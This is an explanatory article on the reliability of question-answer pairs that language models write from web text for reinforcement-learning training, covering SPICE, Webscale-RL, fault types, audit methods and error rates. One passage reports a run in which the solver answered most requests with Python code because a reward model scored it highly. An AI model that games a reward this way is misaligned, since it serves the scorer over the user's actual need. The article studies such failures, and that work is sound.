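# Reliability of question-answer pairs that language models write from web text

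## How models are trained on questions they write from raw documents

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of documents. These documents don't need annotation. They form an unlabelled corpus of web pages, encyclopedia articles, papers and forum threads, with no questions added and no answers marked.

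Later stages of training often need questions with answers that a program can compare with the model's attempts. A question and its stored answer are called a pair, and the stored answer is called the gold answer, whether or not it is true. Competition organisers, exam setters and paid annotators can supply pairs for a charge. A growing number of research groups instead have language models write pairs from raw documents. These pairs are cheap, and usually no one reads them before a model is trained on them.

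### Why developers want pairs from web text

Raw documents are an attractive source of questions because there are so many of them. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists the pretraining sizes of three open models with 8 billion parameters: about 15 trillion tokens for Apertus, 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for Qwen 3. In *Webscale-RL*, Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025) put existing datasets for reinforcement learning at under 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the size. They attribute the small size to the cost of producing questions with checkable answers, and they note that most of the existing data covers mathematics and code.

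Other fields have the same shortage. *CasePlay* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, contrasts costly expert annotation with the steady flow of unlabelled published case reports. In biology, the existing questions also poorly match current research. *BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) found that computational biology accounts for 45% of recent articles in the PubMed index but under 1% of the biology questions in one large set drawn from university textbooks. In principle, a developer who can turn any document into a question can fix both problems by choosing different documents.

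### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Models are trained on the pairs through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a process in which the model receives a question and generates several candidate solutions, a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and a parameter update makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. The model being trained is the solver. A checker is a verifier that uses a rule-based program to compare the solver's final answer with the gold answer. The solver is given only the reward for each solution, not the gold answer or a worked solution.

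A mark of 1 means little by itself, since a question that the solver always gets right has nothing left to teach. The usual remedy is to judge each response against its siblings. The solver answers the same question several times, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's own reward. The difference is the response's advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

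If the checker marks 3 responses correct in a group of 8, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their average is 3/8, or 0.375, which is also the question's pass rate. Each response with a reward of 1 has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each response with a reward of 0 has an advantage of −0.375. The update raises the probability of the three responses marked correct and lowers the probability of the other five. The advantages sum to zero, because 3 × 0.625 and 5 × 0.375 both equal 1.875.

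| Marked correct, out of 8 | Group average | Advantage of a response marked 1 | Advantage of a response marked 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none in the group |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced this mean-centred version and calls it Dr. GRPO. The older and better-known form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives that deviation as √(k(G − k))/G for k correct responses out of G. With 3 correct out of 8, it is about 0.484, so the two advantages become roughly +1.29 and −0.77, which keeps their signs and changes only the size of the step.

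The solver learns nothing from a question in the top and bottom rows of the table, where the checker marks all eight responses 0 or all eight 1. Each mark then equals the average, so every advantage is 0. *DAPO* (2025) adds that such groups weaken and destabilise the update for the whole batch, so its training system samples extra questions and discards those with a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) starts from the same observation.

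The same calculation shows when a faulty pair does harm. If the gold answer is false and none of the eight responses matches it, all the rewards are zero and the pair only wastes some computation. If one response matches the false answer, it receives an advantage of +0.875, the largest possible in a group of eight, while the other seven each receive a small negative advantage, even though some of them may be correct.

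### The SPICE loop, step by step

*SPICE* (Self-Play In Corpus Environments), a 2025 paper by Liu, Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, describes a training loop that runs on raw documents alone. One model plays two roles with the same weights. The writer (the "Challenger") reads a document and produces a question-answer pair, and the solver (the "Reasoner") tries to answer the question.

In each round, the program draws a random document from a corpus of 20,000, half of them mathematical web pages and half general text, and passes a segment of at most 5,992 tokens to the writer. The writer first decides whether the passage suits a multiple-choice question with four options or a question with a short answer, such as an integer, an algebraic expression or a phrase of up to three words. Then it writes the question and the gold answer. Its instructions forbid wording like "according to the text",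 since the solver will not have the text. The system allows the writer up to 1,024 tries per document to produce a usable question.

The solver then answers the question eight times, without the document. A rule-based program called Math-Verify compares each final answer with the gold answer, testing mathematical expressions for equivalence and everything else for an exact match. These eight results determine the solver's advantages, as in the worked group above, and the writer's reward, which is highest when about half of the responses match. The writer receives a small penalty for malformed output. The system computes advantages separately for the two roles and updates the shared weights with both.

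Liu and colleagues ran this for 640 iterations with a batch size of 128 on four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and benchmark scores rose for all four. The design depends on withholding the document from the solver, which could otherwise look the answer up. The writer needs the document because without it, its questions could cover only what the model had already learned. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives this recycling of familiar concepts as the reason for using documents.

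One example from the paper shows how the pairs change during training. The source passage gives the diameter of the Sun (1,391,000 km), the diameter of the Moon (3,475 km) and the distance from the Earth to the Sun (149,600,000 km). At step 50, the question-writing model produced a question about the Moon's diameter, and the gold answer was a number copied from the page. By step 480, it used the same passage to write a puzzle about an alien civilisation whose moon, 3,475 km wide and orbiting at 374,000 km, exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun. The task was to estimate the distance to the star, and the gold answer was option B, 149,600,000 km.

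Equal apparent size means equal ratios of width to distance, so the star's distance is 1,391,000 × 374,000 / 3,475, or about 149,708,000 km. That differs from the gold answer by 0.07%. The gap comes from rounding, since working back from the passage's 149,600,000 km puts the moon about 373,700 km away, which rounds to 374,000. The gap is harmless here because the four options are widely spaced and B is clearly the closest. If the writer had posed the same puzzle as an integer question, a solver that divided correctly would have produced a different number from the stored one, and a strict comparison would have marked it wrong.

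### Who writes the pairs

SPICE has the trained model write its own question-answer pairs from documents. *CasePlay* applies the same idea to 4,281 open-access clinical case reports, but uses only multiple-choice questions and separately updated models for writing and solving them. As in SPICE, the solver does not see the source document. Training a model on questions it writes itself allows the questions to get harder as the solver improves. The weakness is that a small model writes questions about clinical cases it cannot yet reason about well.

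Other groups have a separate and usually stronger model write all the pairs before training starts. Cen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Hsu and colleagues ran a pipeline of language models over 77,700 research articles, obtained 345,000 mostly multiple-choice pairs, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on selections from them. *ARES* (2026) also starts from raw pretraining documents, and it adds a weighted list of scoring criteria to each question and reference answer, for cases where simply matching the reference answer would be too crude a test. As a comparison for SPICE, Liu and colleagues had a stronger, fixed model with 32 billion parameters write the questions while the small model only solved them. Developers can inspect, filter and reuse a finished set of pairs in a way that they cannot with pairs generated and discarded during training. But the set does not adjust to the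 solver, and any mistake that inspection misses stays in it for every later user.

In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the writer invents mathematics questions without documents, so there is no source text to take a gold answer from. Instead, the solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the gold answer, called a pseudo-label because a model supplied it. The researchers sampled 200 questions after each of the first three rounds of training and compared the pseudo-labels with answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Agreement fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%, as the questions got harder and the majority vote became less reliable. Because GPT-4o can also be wrong, these figures measure agreement between two models and only estimate accuracy, and they cover only mathematics.

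*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used neither a document nor a gold answer. It replaced the gold answer with a reward model, a separate network that scores how good a response looks. This avoids errors in gold answers but introduces errors from the reward model. Some runs degenerated into nonsense. In one recurring pattern, the solver answered most requests with Python code, even when code was no use, because the reward model gave it high scores.

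Models can also be trained by reinforcement learning on raw text without any questions. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) hide the next sentence of a document and reward the model for predicting it. A second language model judges whether the prediction and the real sentence mean the same thing. The real sentence comes directly from the document, so no model can introduce errors by writing it, but the judge can still make mistakes. The next sentence of a web page is also often only one of many reasonable continuations.

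### The claim that grounding prevents hallucination

A gold answer is grounded if the source document supports it. Grounding is central to Liu and colleagues' case. They argue that a model trained without documents learns from its own factual errors, which compound from round to round, and they cite R-Zero's falling label accuracy as an example. They write that grounding in documents prevents hallucination (the fluent statement of things that are false or unsupported), "ensuring factual accuracy throughout the self-play loop".

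This claim is partly convincing. Copying 3,475 km from a page is safer than recalling it, and SPICE does not use the solver's majority answer to decide what is correct, so a common mistake cannot become the gold answer the way it can in R-Zero. The rest of the claim needs testing, because a model still writes the gold answer from the document. If it misreads a table, drops a condition or makes a calculation error, the stored answer will be wrong even though the document was right.

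SPICE instructs the model to avoid single, directly stated facts and to write questions that connect several pieces of information, so the model often has to work out the answer itself. This makes such mistakes more likely than the phrase "extracted from the document" suggests. In the alien eclipse puzzle, the answer did appear in the document, but the model constructed the question, so the pair is sound only if the question correctly leads to that answer.

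The SPICE training loop also has no step that would catch a badly constructed question-answer pair. SPICE counts a question as valid if it has the correct format and a program can parse it. The prompts do ask the model that writes the question to solve it, look for other readings and return an empty string if the document does not yield an answer. But the model performs these checks on its own work, in the same output that contains the pair. The training program checks only the format of that output, so it accepts a well-formatted pair even if the gold answer is false, and may reject a true one because of a stray bracket. *CasePlay* found that well-formed questions can still be poor. It ran SPICE on medical reports and selected the questions that the solver answered correctly half the time, which are the ones SPICE rewards most. Of these, 31.3% scored 0.6 or lower on a rubric that covers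 reasoning depth and the quality of the answer options. The rubric measures quality and is weak evidence of truth, so this figure is not an estimate of how many gold answers were false.

A model may also fail to use a source it has been given. *PageRecall* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from scientific literature and cites its evidence. The cited text supported only 39 of 67 answer components. In the multiple-choice part, unsupported answers were about as likely to be right (15 of 16) as supported ones (22 of 25). The numbers are small, and the system was answering questions, not writing them. Still, a model that wrote questions in the same way would store gold answers from its own memory while appearing to take them from the source.

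An answer grounded in a web page is false whenever the page is false, and a general web corpus contains many outdated figures, jokes and errors. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) report in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* that even an answer key produced by running code, and therefore correct by construction, was not enough to rid a model of its misconceptions.

Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence for grounding. Models trained with documents scored higher on benchmarks than models trained without them. This supports using documents, but the models could have scored higher even if a fair number of the gold answers were false, provided the sound pairs outweighed them. Finding out how many are false requires checking the pairs.

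### Where a wrong mark comes from

Any error in the earlier steps reaches the solver as a wrong mark. This is either a false negative, where the checker marks a correct response wrong, or a false positive, where it marks a wrong response correct. If four responses in the earlier group of eight are correct, accurate marks would give each of them an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong response −0.5. If the checker marks one of the correct responses wrong, that response gets −0.375, so training pushes the solver away from a correct answer. The other three correct responses rise to +0.625, and the four wrong responses are penalised less than they should be, at −0.375.

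False negatives and false positives can each come from a wrong gold answer or from a faulty comparison. For example, the step-50 question about the Moon offered 34,750 km as one of its wrong options. If the writer had stored that option as the gold answer, even a flawless checker would have marked every solver response of 3,475 km wrong (a false negative) and every response of 34,750 km right (a false positive). Improving the checker would not prevent these errors, because the gold answer itself would be false.

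An error in comparing the solver's response with the gold answer leaves the gold answer intact. If the gold answer is "Newton's third law" and the solver replies "the law of action and reaction", an exact-match rule scores the reply 0. A looser rule that searches the response for the stored phrase would accept "Newton's third law does not apply here", which is a false positive. A better checker, or a judge that recognizes paraphrases, can correct these errors.

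Some wrong marks fit neither description, because the fault is in the question. When asked for the distance from the Earth to the Moon, a solver might give the average in one response and the closest approach in another. Both are defensible, but the gold answer is only one of them, so the other response gets a 0 even though the checker works as intended. A question is ambiguous if it has more than one defensible answer as worded. It is unanswerable, and no response to it deserves a 1, if it has no correct answer or if nobody could understand or answer it without the document.

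Errors in the gold answer and errors in the comparison also affect what the solver learns in different ways. A comparison error depends on phrasing, so the checker may reject two correct responses in a group and accept a third that says the same thing in other words. Training then gradually shifts the solver towards phrasings that the checker accepts. If the gold answer is false, a working checker rejects every correct response each time the question comes up and gives a 1 only to false responses.

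## How generated pairs go wrong, and how often

When answers are compared correctly, a wrong mark comes from a fault in the gold answer or the question. Each can fail in several ways. To make the differences easier to see, all the examples come from the invented web page below. Its count of the planets is out of date, but its other statements about astronomy are true.

> The Solar System has nine planets, and Jupiter is the largest. In 1610 Galileo saw four moons beside it: Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto. Ganymede, the biggest of them, is wider than the planet Mercury. Voyager 1 flew past Jupiter in 1979 and photographed active volcanoes on Io. The club meets on Thursdays to observe.

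A writer could produce all of these pairs from it:

| Fault | Question | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answer | Which spacecraft was the first to fly past Jupiter? | Voyager 1 |
| False or outdated source | How many planets does the Solar System have? | 9 |
| Wrong calculation | How many years after Galileo saw Jupiter's four moons did Voyager 1 fly past the planet? | 379 |
| Several right answers | Which moon of Jupiter did Galileo see in 1610? | Io |
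| Needs the passage | On which day does the club meet? | Thursday |
| False premise | In what year did Voyager 1 land on Io? | 1979 |
| Answer given away | Ganymede is a moon of Jupiter and is wider than Mercury. Which moon of Jupiter is wider than Mercury? | Ganymede |
| Two right options | Which of these moons did Galileo see in 1610? A) Titan B) Europa C) Callisto D) Triton | B |
| No right option | Which is the largest moon of Jupiter? A) Io B) Europa C) Callisto D) Amalthea | C |

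All nine are well formed, so a program that checks only the format would accept them.

### Answering with the passage and without it

One way to look for faulty pairs is to have a capable model answer each question several times with the passage and several times without it. If a pair is sound, the answers with the passage should nearly always match the gold answer, and the answers without it should match about as often as the model knows the fact. Most, but not all, faulty pairs break this pattern.

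The wrong calculation is the easiest error to catch. The difference between 1979 and 1610 is 369, and a model will get that almost every time if it has the passage or remembers both dates. Its answers with and without the passage will then agree with each other and differ from the gold answer.

The unsupported answer is harder. The passage mentions only one spacecraft and gives no order of arrival. Pioneer 10 had already flown past Jupiter in 1973, so the gold answer is false as well as ungrounded. Given the passage, a careful model replies that the text doesn't settle the question, while a careless one picks the only spacecraft mentioned and matches the gold answer. Without the passage, a model that knows the history answers Pioneer 10. If the writer had stored "Pioneer 10" from its own memory, the pair would still be ungrounded, but the gold answer would be true. It makes sense to record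 these two cases separately because a false answer misleads the solver, whereas a true but ungrounded one does no harm by itself but suggests that the writer is not sticking to its documents.

The answer of nine planets is faithful to the page but out of date, because astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, which left eight. A model answers nine when given the passage and eight without it. A sound pair about an obscure fact can produce the same pattern, since the model gives the passage's answer only when it has the passage. Repeating the question without the passage helps a little to distinguish the two cases. When a model hasn't learned a fact, its answers tend to vary, whereas here it answers eight each time. But a model can also repeat a popular misconception consistently when the page is right, so someone has to check another source. The quality check that Cen and colleagues ran on their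 pairs would not catch the error, because its prompt tests whether the answer is correct according to the original material, and nine is.

If a question has several right answers, the model's answers can vary whether or not it has the passage. Any of the four moons correctly answers the question about Galileo. If the model names each equally often, a quarter of its responses match "Io" and the checker marks the rest wrong. If it strongly prefers Ganymede, almost none of its responses match and the question looks very hard.

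People disagree about which questions are ambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) re-examined AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions in which each reading has its own rewritten question and answer. Some questions had only one answer as originally worded, and the extra answers appeared only after the rewrite changed the question. Others lacked a valid reading, had several rewrites with the same answer, or had a false answer. The sensible test is therefore whether the original wording supports more than one answer.

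The question about the club is clear when read with the passage, and every answer will then be Thursday, but nobody can tell which club it means without the passage. A model that guesses a weekday at random has a one-in-seven chance of matching that answer. In a group of eight such guesses, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (6/7)⁸, or about 71%, so the solver will usually receive a reward for luck. Liu and colleagues ban certain phrases in SPICE, but the ban would not catch this question, because it contains none of them.

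Testing a model with and without the passage may not reveal that a question has a false premise. For example, Voyager 1 never landed on Io, so a question about the year it landed has no correct answer. A good model will reject the premise in both conditions, and the checker will mark its response wrong. A model that accepts the premise will answer 1979, because that is the only year in the passage connected to Voyager 1, and probably also the year it learned in training. Its answers then match the gold answer in both conditions, so the pair looks sound and fairly easy.

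A generated question can also give its answer away. If its opening sentence names Ganymede and the answer is "Ganymede", any model that can read will get it right, even if it knows nothing about astronomy. Replacing the name with an invented one distinguishes such a question from one that is just easy. If the model then answers with the invented name, it was copying from the question.

Multiple-choice questions can have two additional faults. When two options are right, as with Europa and Callisto, the model's answers can split between them in both conditions, and the checker rejects every response that picks the one not marked as the gold answer. When the right option is missing, a model that would otherwise answer correctly may pick the closest option. Callisto is the largest moon listed, so a model that would have answered Ganymede picks Callisto, option C. This happens to be the gold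 answer, so the pair again looks sound.

The SPICE prompts require the writer to look for other readings only when the question calls for a short answer. The multiple-choice prompt requires three wrong options that are "genuinely plausible" and has the writer redesign them if a student could eliminate two without full understanding. It never requires the writer to confirm that those three options are actually wrong. Making wrong options more plausible without that check increases the risk that one of them is right.

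Damaged text, which is common in scraped web pages, can also produce gold answers that no correct response could match. *Jarvis* (2026), a paper on a speech assistant, includes an audit prompt with a label for such answers. Its examples include leftover citation markers, a sentence cut off before the relevant fact, a stray character, and a yes/no answer to a question that isn't a yes/no question. These gold answers do less harm than plausible false ones because a solver is unlikely to reproduce them and earn a reward.

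### How to audit a set of pairs

Some faulty pairs produce perfect agreement, so comparing two sets of model answers can't establish how many pairs are faulty. People have to read a random sample to estimate that. The sample should come from the pairs that remain after all filtering, since those are the ones the solver will train on. A sample taken before filtering is also useful, but it measures how good the writer is. In a loop like SPICE, the developers also have to save the pairs, which the system otherwise discards, and draw separate samples from early, middle and late training. The writer changes throughout, so an error rate from step 50 may not hold at step 480.

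Two annotators then work through the sample separately. For each pair they:

1. read the question alone and answer it, using a calculator and a search engine;
2. note anything wrong with the question, such as a false premise or a missing detail;
3. read the source passage and answer again;
4. look at the gold answer and compare it with their own.

Annotators should see the question before the gold answer and the source page. Someone who has just seen "379" is more likely to accept it than to do the subtraction, and after reading about the astronomy club, an annotator no longer notices that the question doesn't identify it. Annotators need a search engine because the audit checks whether the gold answer is true, not whether they remember it. They should use a source other than the original page, or they will confirm its mistakes.

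Every miss is then labeled as one of the faults above, a damaged gold answer, a difference in wording only, or an annotator's mistake. Without the last label, annotators' errors would count against the model that wrote the pairs. The notes from step 2 are needed because faulty questions can still produce matches. An annotator who accepts the false premise that Voyager landed will answer 1979 and record a match, so counting only misses would leave out false premises and questions that give their answers away.

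When there are good arguments both for and against accepting a pair, a separate label is better than a forced decision. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes a review that used such a label for a benchmark based on Wikipedia pages. The researchers had noticed that the evidence did not justify some gold answers, and that some model answers were marked wrong only because the gold list omitted them. They reviewed the candidate answers by hand, checking the full documents and searching the web, and labelled each one a match, debatable or no match. They removed the debatable answers before calculating scores.

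Removing debatable pairs is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs clean questions, but it would be a mistake in an audit of training data, because the solver trains on those pairs too. The straightforward solution is to report two rates. If 150 pairs contain 19 clear faults and 9 debatable ones, the fault rate is 12.7% counting only the clear faults and 18.7% counting both.

Studies should also report how well their annotators agreed. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a set of synthesised questions, three annotators each rated 90 ambiguous questions and 90 unambiguous ones. They agreed fairly well on whether the questions sounded natural, with kappas of 0.632 and 0.669, and rated the ambiguous ones as slightly more natural (2.91 out of 3, against 2.86). They agreed less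 on whether the answers were correct for the ambiguous questions than for the unambiguous ones, even though the researchers had simplified the task for the ambiguous questions. Fluent wording is evidently a poor guide to whether a question has one answer, and counts of ambiguous questions will be less reliable than counts of arithmetic errors.

### What a sample can rule out

Suppose that the annotators read 100 pairs and find no faults. If the true fault rate is f, the chance of drawing 100 sound pairs in a row is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. At a fault rate of 1%, that chance is about 37%, so a clean sample would be no surprise. It falls to 5% when

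f = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The audit therefore gives 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3%. For any sample with no faults, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of pairs checked. In a set of 1.2 million pairs, the size of the one that Cen and colleagues built, a 3% fault rate would mean 36,000 faulty pairs. Lowering the limit to 1% would require checking about 300 pairs and finding no faults.

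If the sample does contain faults, the observed rate needs an interval on both sides. Take 19 faults in 150 pairs. The observed rate p is 19/150, or 12.7%. The Wilson interval, a standard method that also behaves well when faults are rare, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the part before the ± sign is 0.127 + 0.013, or about 0.140, and the part after it is about 0.055. Dividing by 1.026 gives 8.3% and 18.9%. So the true rate could plausibly be one in twelve or nearly one in five. With four times as many pairs and the same share of faults (76 in 600), the interval narrows to between 10% and 16%.

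The rates for individual faults are much less certain. If 3 of the 150 pairs have several right answers, the estimated rate is 2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 5.7%. From an audit of this size, a developer can learn whether the set has a serious problem, and perhaps which fault is the most common, but can't rank the rarer ones.

These intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the annotators are right. If annotators catch only three faults in four and raise no false alarms, an observed rate of 12.7% corresponds to a true rate of about 17%. A larger sample would narrow the interval but not correct the underestimate.

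### Published error rates

Liu and colleagues report no human audit of the SPICE pairs in their paper or its appendices. Cen and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model from the same family as the one that wrote their pairs, to check each pair against its source and look for questions that give away the answer. They acknowledge that the pairs can contain errors or hallucinations, but report no human audit or error rate for the 1.2 million pairs in the finished set.

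Two published example pairs both come from a Wikipedia article about Alterna Bank, a Canadian online bank. The first question is whether the bank belongs to the country's deposit insurance scheme, and the gold answer is yes. The article supports that answer, but a solver that knows nothing about the bank has an even chance of guessing it, and a better chance if it assumes that banks usually have deposit insurance. The second question is what is notable about how customers reach their accounts, compared with most online banks. The gold answer is that some accounts are accessible through branches. That is clearly the intended answer to anyone reading the article, but without the article "notable" could refer to several things. The gold answer will also become false if the branches close. Two pairs chosen for display can't give an error rate, but they show that a pair can pass an automatic check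 for correctness and leakage and still be a weak test.

*BharatSynthQA* (2026) reports a human audit of pairs generated from text passages about Indian temples and religious heritage. Three evaluators each reviewed the same 200 pairs and marked 15.83% of the answers incorrect. This must mean 95 of their 600 ratings, because no whole number of pairs out of 200 gives that percentage. The number of pairs that at least one evaluator marked incorrect could be anywhere from about 32, if the evaluators always agreed, to 95, if no two of them marked the same answer incorrect.

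Treating the 600 ratings as independent would give an interval of 13% to 19%, but they cover only 200 pairs, with three ratings each. A calculation with 200 gives the more cautious range of 11% to 22%. The sample was taken before filtering, when a judge kept 75% of the pairs. Filtering presumably lowered the error rate, though only a second sample could show by how much. The topic is narrow, so 16% can't be taken as the rate for web text in general. It is still more relevant than the next three figures because the pairs came from written documents and people checked them.

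The best-described human audit covers programming tasks. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write competition-style tasks, solutions and tests. They ran several solution programs on each test input and used the most common output as the expected output, or pseudo-label. They then examined 150 random tasks by hand and judged that 90.0% of the tasks were well defined, 87.3% of the chosen solutions were correct and 87.3% of the test labels were correct. The last two figures each correspond to 19 errors in 150, the case worked out above.

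These errors remained even though Wu and colleagues had already removed about 36.9% of the tasks because GPT-5 failed every test on them. They reasoned that such a strong model would fail completely only if something was wrong with the task. The audit found that in 94% of the cases with wrong labels, the task asked for a function but didn't specify its input and output in the standard way, and the tests ended up with empty expected outputs. A simple rule now rejects such tasks, so the 12.7% error rate for labels describes the set before this rule. The errors in the solutions need other remedies.

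In an earlier trial on 500 existing tasks with trusted tests, the same voting method mislabelled 5.27% of the test outputs. That rate is lower, but it isn't directly comparable because it counts single outputs rather than tasks. The trial was also unlikely to expose the empty outputs, which came from the way models had written the new tasks. Testing a labelling method only on clean, human-made questions can therefore miss the most common fault in generated ones.

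Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels against GPT-4o and found that it fell from 79% to 63% across rounds. With 200 questions per round, the 95% interval for this 16-point fall is about 7 to 25 points, so the overall decline is not just noise, though the last drop, from 69% to 63%, could be.

The solver was improving at the same time. On the first round's questions, its agreement with GPT-4o rose from 48% before training to 61% after the third round. On the third round's questions, the final solver agreed with GPT-4o only 50.5% of the time. Its labels got worse because the questions got harder faster than it improved. GPT-4o probably also made more mistakes on the harder questions, which may explain some of the apparent decline.

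The results of *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) fit this explanation. The model in that study also labelled mathematics questions for itself, but the questions came from a fixed pool, with no writer making new and harder ones. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from round to round, so accuracy does not always decline when a model labels its own training data.

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the R-Zero design to images. One model writes questions about an image, and another answers them with the image in view. Over three rounds, the estimated accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 72% to 65% and then 61%, on questions about the same 200 images, as marked by another language model, ChatGLM-Flash. If there was one question per image, the interval for the 11-point fall runs from about 2 to 20 points. The R-Zero and VisPlay teams overlap and used much the same method,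 so the second result is a useful extension but not a fully independent confirmation. He, Huang and colleagues list the lack of a definitive way to verify the generated data as a limitation.

The table converts all of these figures to error rates. The intervals are Wilson intervals and cover sampling error only.

| Source | What the pairs are about | What counted as an error | Who judged | Error rate | 95% interval |
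|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BharatSynthQA* | Text passages on temples and heritage | Incorrect answer, before filtering | Three people | 15.8% | 11–22% |
| Wu and colleagues | Programming tasks | Incorrect solution | People | 12.7% | 8–19% |
| Wu and colleagues | Programming tasks | Poorly defined task | People | 10.0% | 6–16% |
| Huang and colleagues, round 1 | Mathematics, no documents | Disagreement with GPT-4o | A model | 21% | 16–27% |
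| Huang and colleagues, round 3 | Mathematics, no documents | Disagreement with GPT-4o | A model | 37% | 31–44% |
| He and colleagues, round 1 | Web images | Disagreement with ChatGLM-Flash | A model | 28% | 22–35% |
| He and colleagues, round 3 | Web images | Disagreement with ChatGLM-Flash | A model | 39% | 33–46% |

R-Zero, X-Coder and VisPlay do not use web text, so their error rates may not apply to pairs written from web pages. The rates could be too high, because a model that copies a number from a page doesn't depend on a majority vote. They could also be too low, because mathematics and programming questions usually have one definite answer, while web pages introduce outdated facts and loose wording. Without an audit, a developer would be safer assuming that one pair in eight is faulty than that hardly any are.

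Existing benchmarks give some evidence of how often questions have several right answers. *A²Search* (2025) collected six attempts at each question from each of five models that can search for information, then used an automatic procedure to check whether the evidence supported answers other than the gold one. It found valid alternatives for 7.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, 12.7% in Natural Questions, 14.7% in PopQA and 19.7% in MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. *A²Search* calls this a coarse estimate. It could be too low, because the procedure can only find alternatives that one of the five models produced, or too high, because the procedure may accept some that a person would reject. The higher rate for MuSiQue suggests that the problem may be more common in systems like SPICE, which push the writer towards questions that combine several pieces of information.

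## Choosing documents, question formats and answers

Before a model writes any pairs, the developer has to choose the source documents, the type of question and the source of the gold answers. Each choice should affect how many pairs are faulty. But for the systems below, developers didn't count the faulty pairs from each option. They trained models and compared benchmark scores, which also depend on the topics and difficulty of the questions. Most of the effects on the error rate are therefore what we would expect from how each method works, not measured results.

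### Webscale-RL, from document to pair

Scraped web pages include menus, adverts, cookie notices and fragments of articles. A model given only a menu has nothing to ask about and may invent something. A fragment such as "The club meets on Thursdays" can lead to a question that nobody can answer without the page. Removing such documents should reduce unsupported answers and unanswerable questions.

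Webscale-RL, the pipeline that Cen and colleagues built at Salesforce, starts by filtering documents. Simple rules discard the obviously poor ones. GPT-4.1 then rejects pages that are mostly boilerplate, as well as fragments with too little context to verify an answer. It is prompted to check whether a document is informative and self-contained, has enough depth and clarity, and canyield a question and answer, but not whether the document is true. The astronomy page that lists nine planets would probably pass, and so would a fluent page of medical misinformation.

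GPT-4.1-mini next assigns each remaining document to a domain, such as healthcare or commerce, and lists up to three personas, or kinds of reader who might be interested in it. For a healthcare document, these might be a medical expert, a patient and a health journalist. The domain determines which example pairs are included in the writer's prompt, and the persona sets the question's point of view. Both are meant to add variety, but they could either reduce or increase errors. Good examples should prevent some badly formed questions, but a question that reflects one reader's interests can be vague to everyone else. For example, the question about what is "notable" about Alterna Bank came from the persona of a commerce student.

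GPT-4.1 then writes a question-answer pair for each document and persona. Both the question and the answer must come entirely from the document, and the answer must be short and easy to verify, such as a number, a date or a name. Cen and colleagues argue that the model therefore only has to extract an answer, not solve a problem. This should reduce errors, whereas the SPICE prompts rule out directly stated facts, which should make errors more likely.

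The solver won't have the document, so the question has to include any necessary context. Cen and colleagues say they instruct the writer to do this, but the prompt template in their appendix doesn't contain that instruction. The example pairs may convey it instead. The final check covers only unsupported answers and questions that give the answer away, so "On which day does the club meet?" would pass even though it doesn't name the club.

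The 1.2 million pairs come from roughly 1 million documents. About 550,000 are from DCLM, a filtered web crawl, 350,000 are from Wikipedia, and the rest are from collections of mathematics and code. With three personas per document, the pipeline could have produced up to 3 million pairs. Cen and colleagues don't report how many documents or pairs each step removed, so it is hard to tell how strict the filters were.

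Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 150,000 of the question-answer pairs after a short supervised stage on 10,000 worked examples. A language model judged whether each response matched the reference answer. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 52.1. The best alternative, which continued pretraining on documents that a language model had cleaned up, reached 48.7. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 47.6 to 58.0, while the two programming scores rose by half a point or less. About 100,000 of the pairs came from an existing collection of mathematics problems with solutions, which may explain part of the gain on MATH500.

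Cen and colleagues also report that their method is up to 100 times more efficient than continued pretraining. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training on pairs from about 10 million tokens of documents improved the model as much as continued pretraining on 1 billion. This comparison counts only the source documents, not the 16 responses that the solver generated for each question or the cost of having GPT-4.1 write the pairs.

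The pairs are clearly useful for training, but their accuracy is unknown without a human audit. Cen and colleagues also did not train a model on unfiltered pairs, so their results do not show whether the document filter and the final check made any difference.

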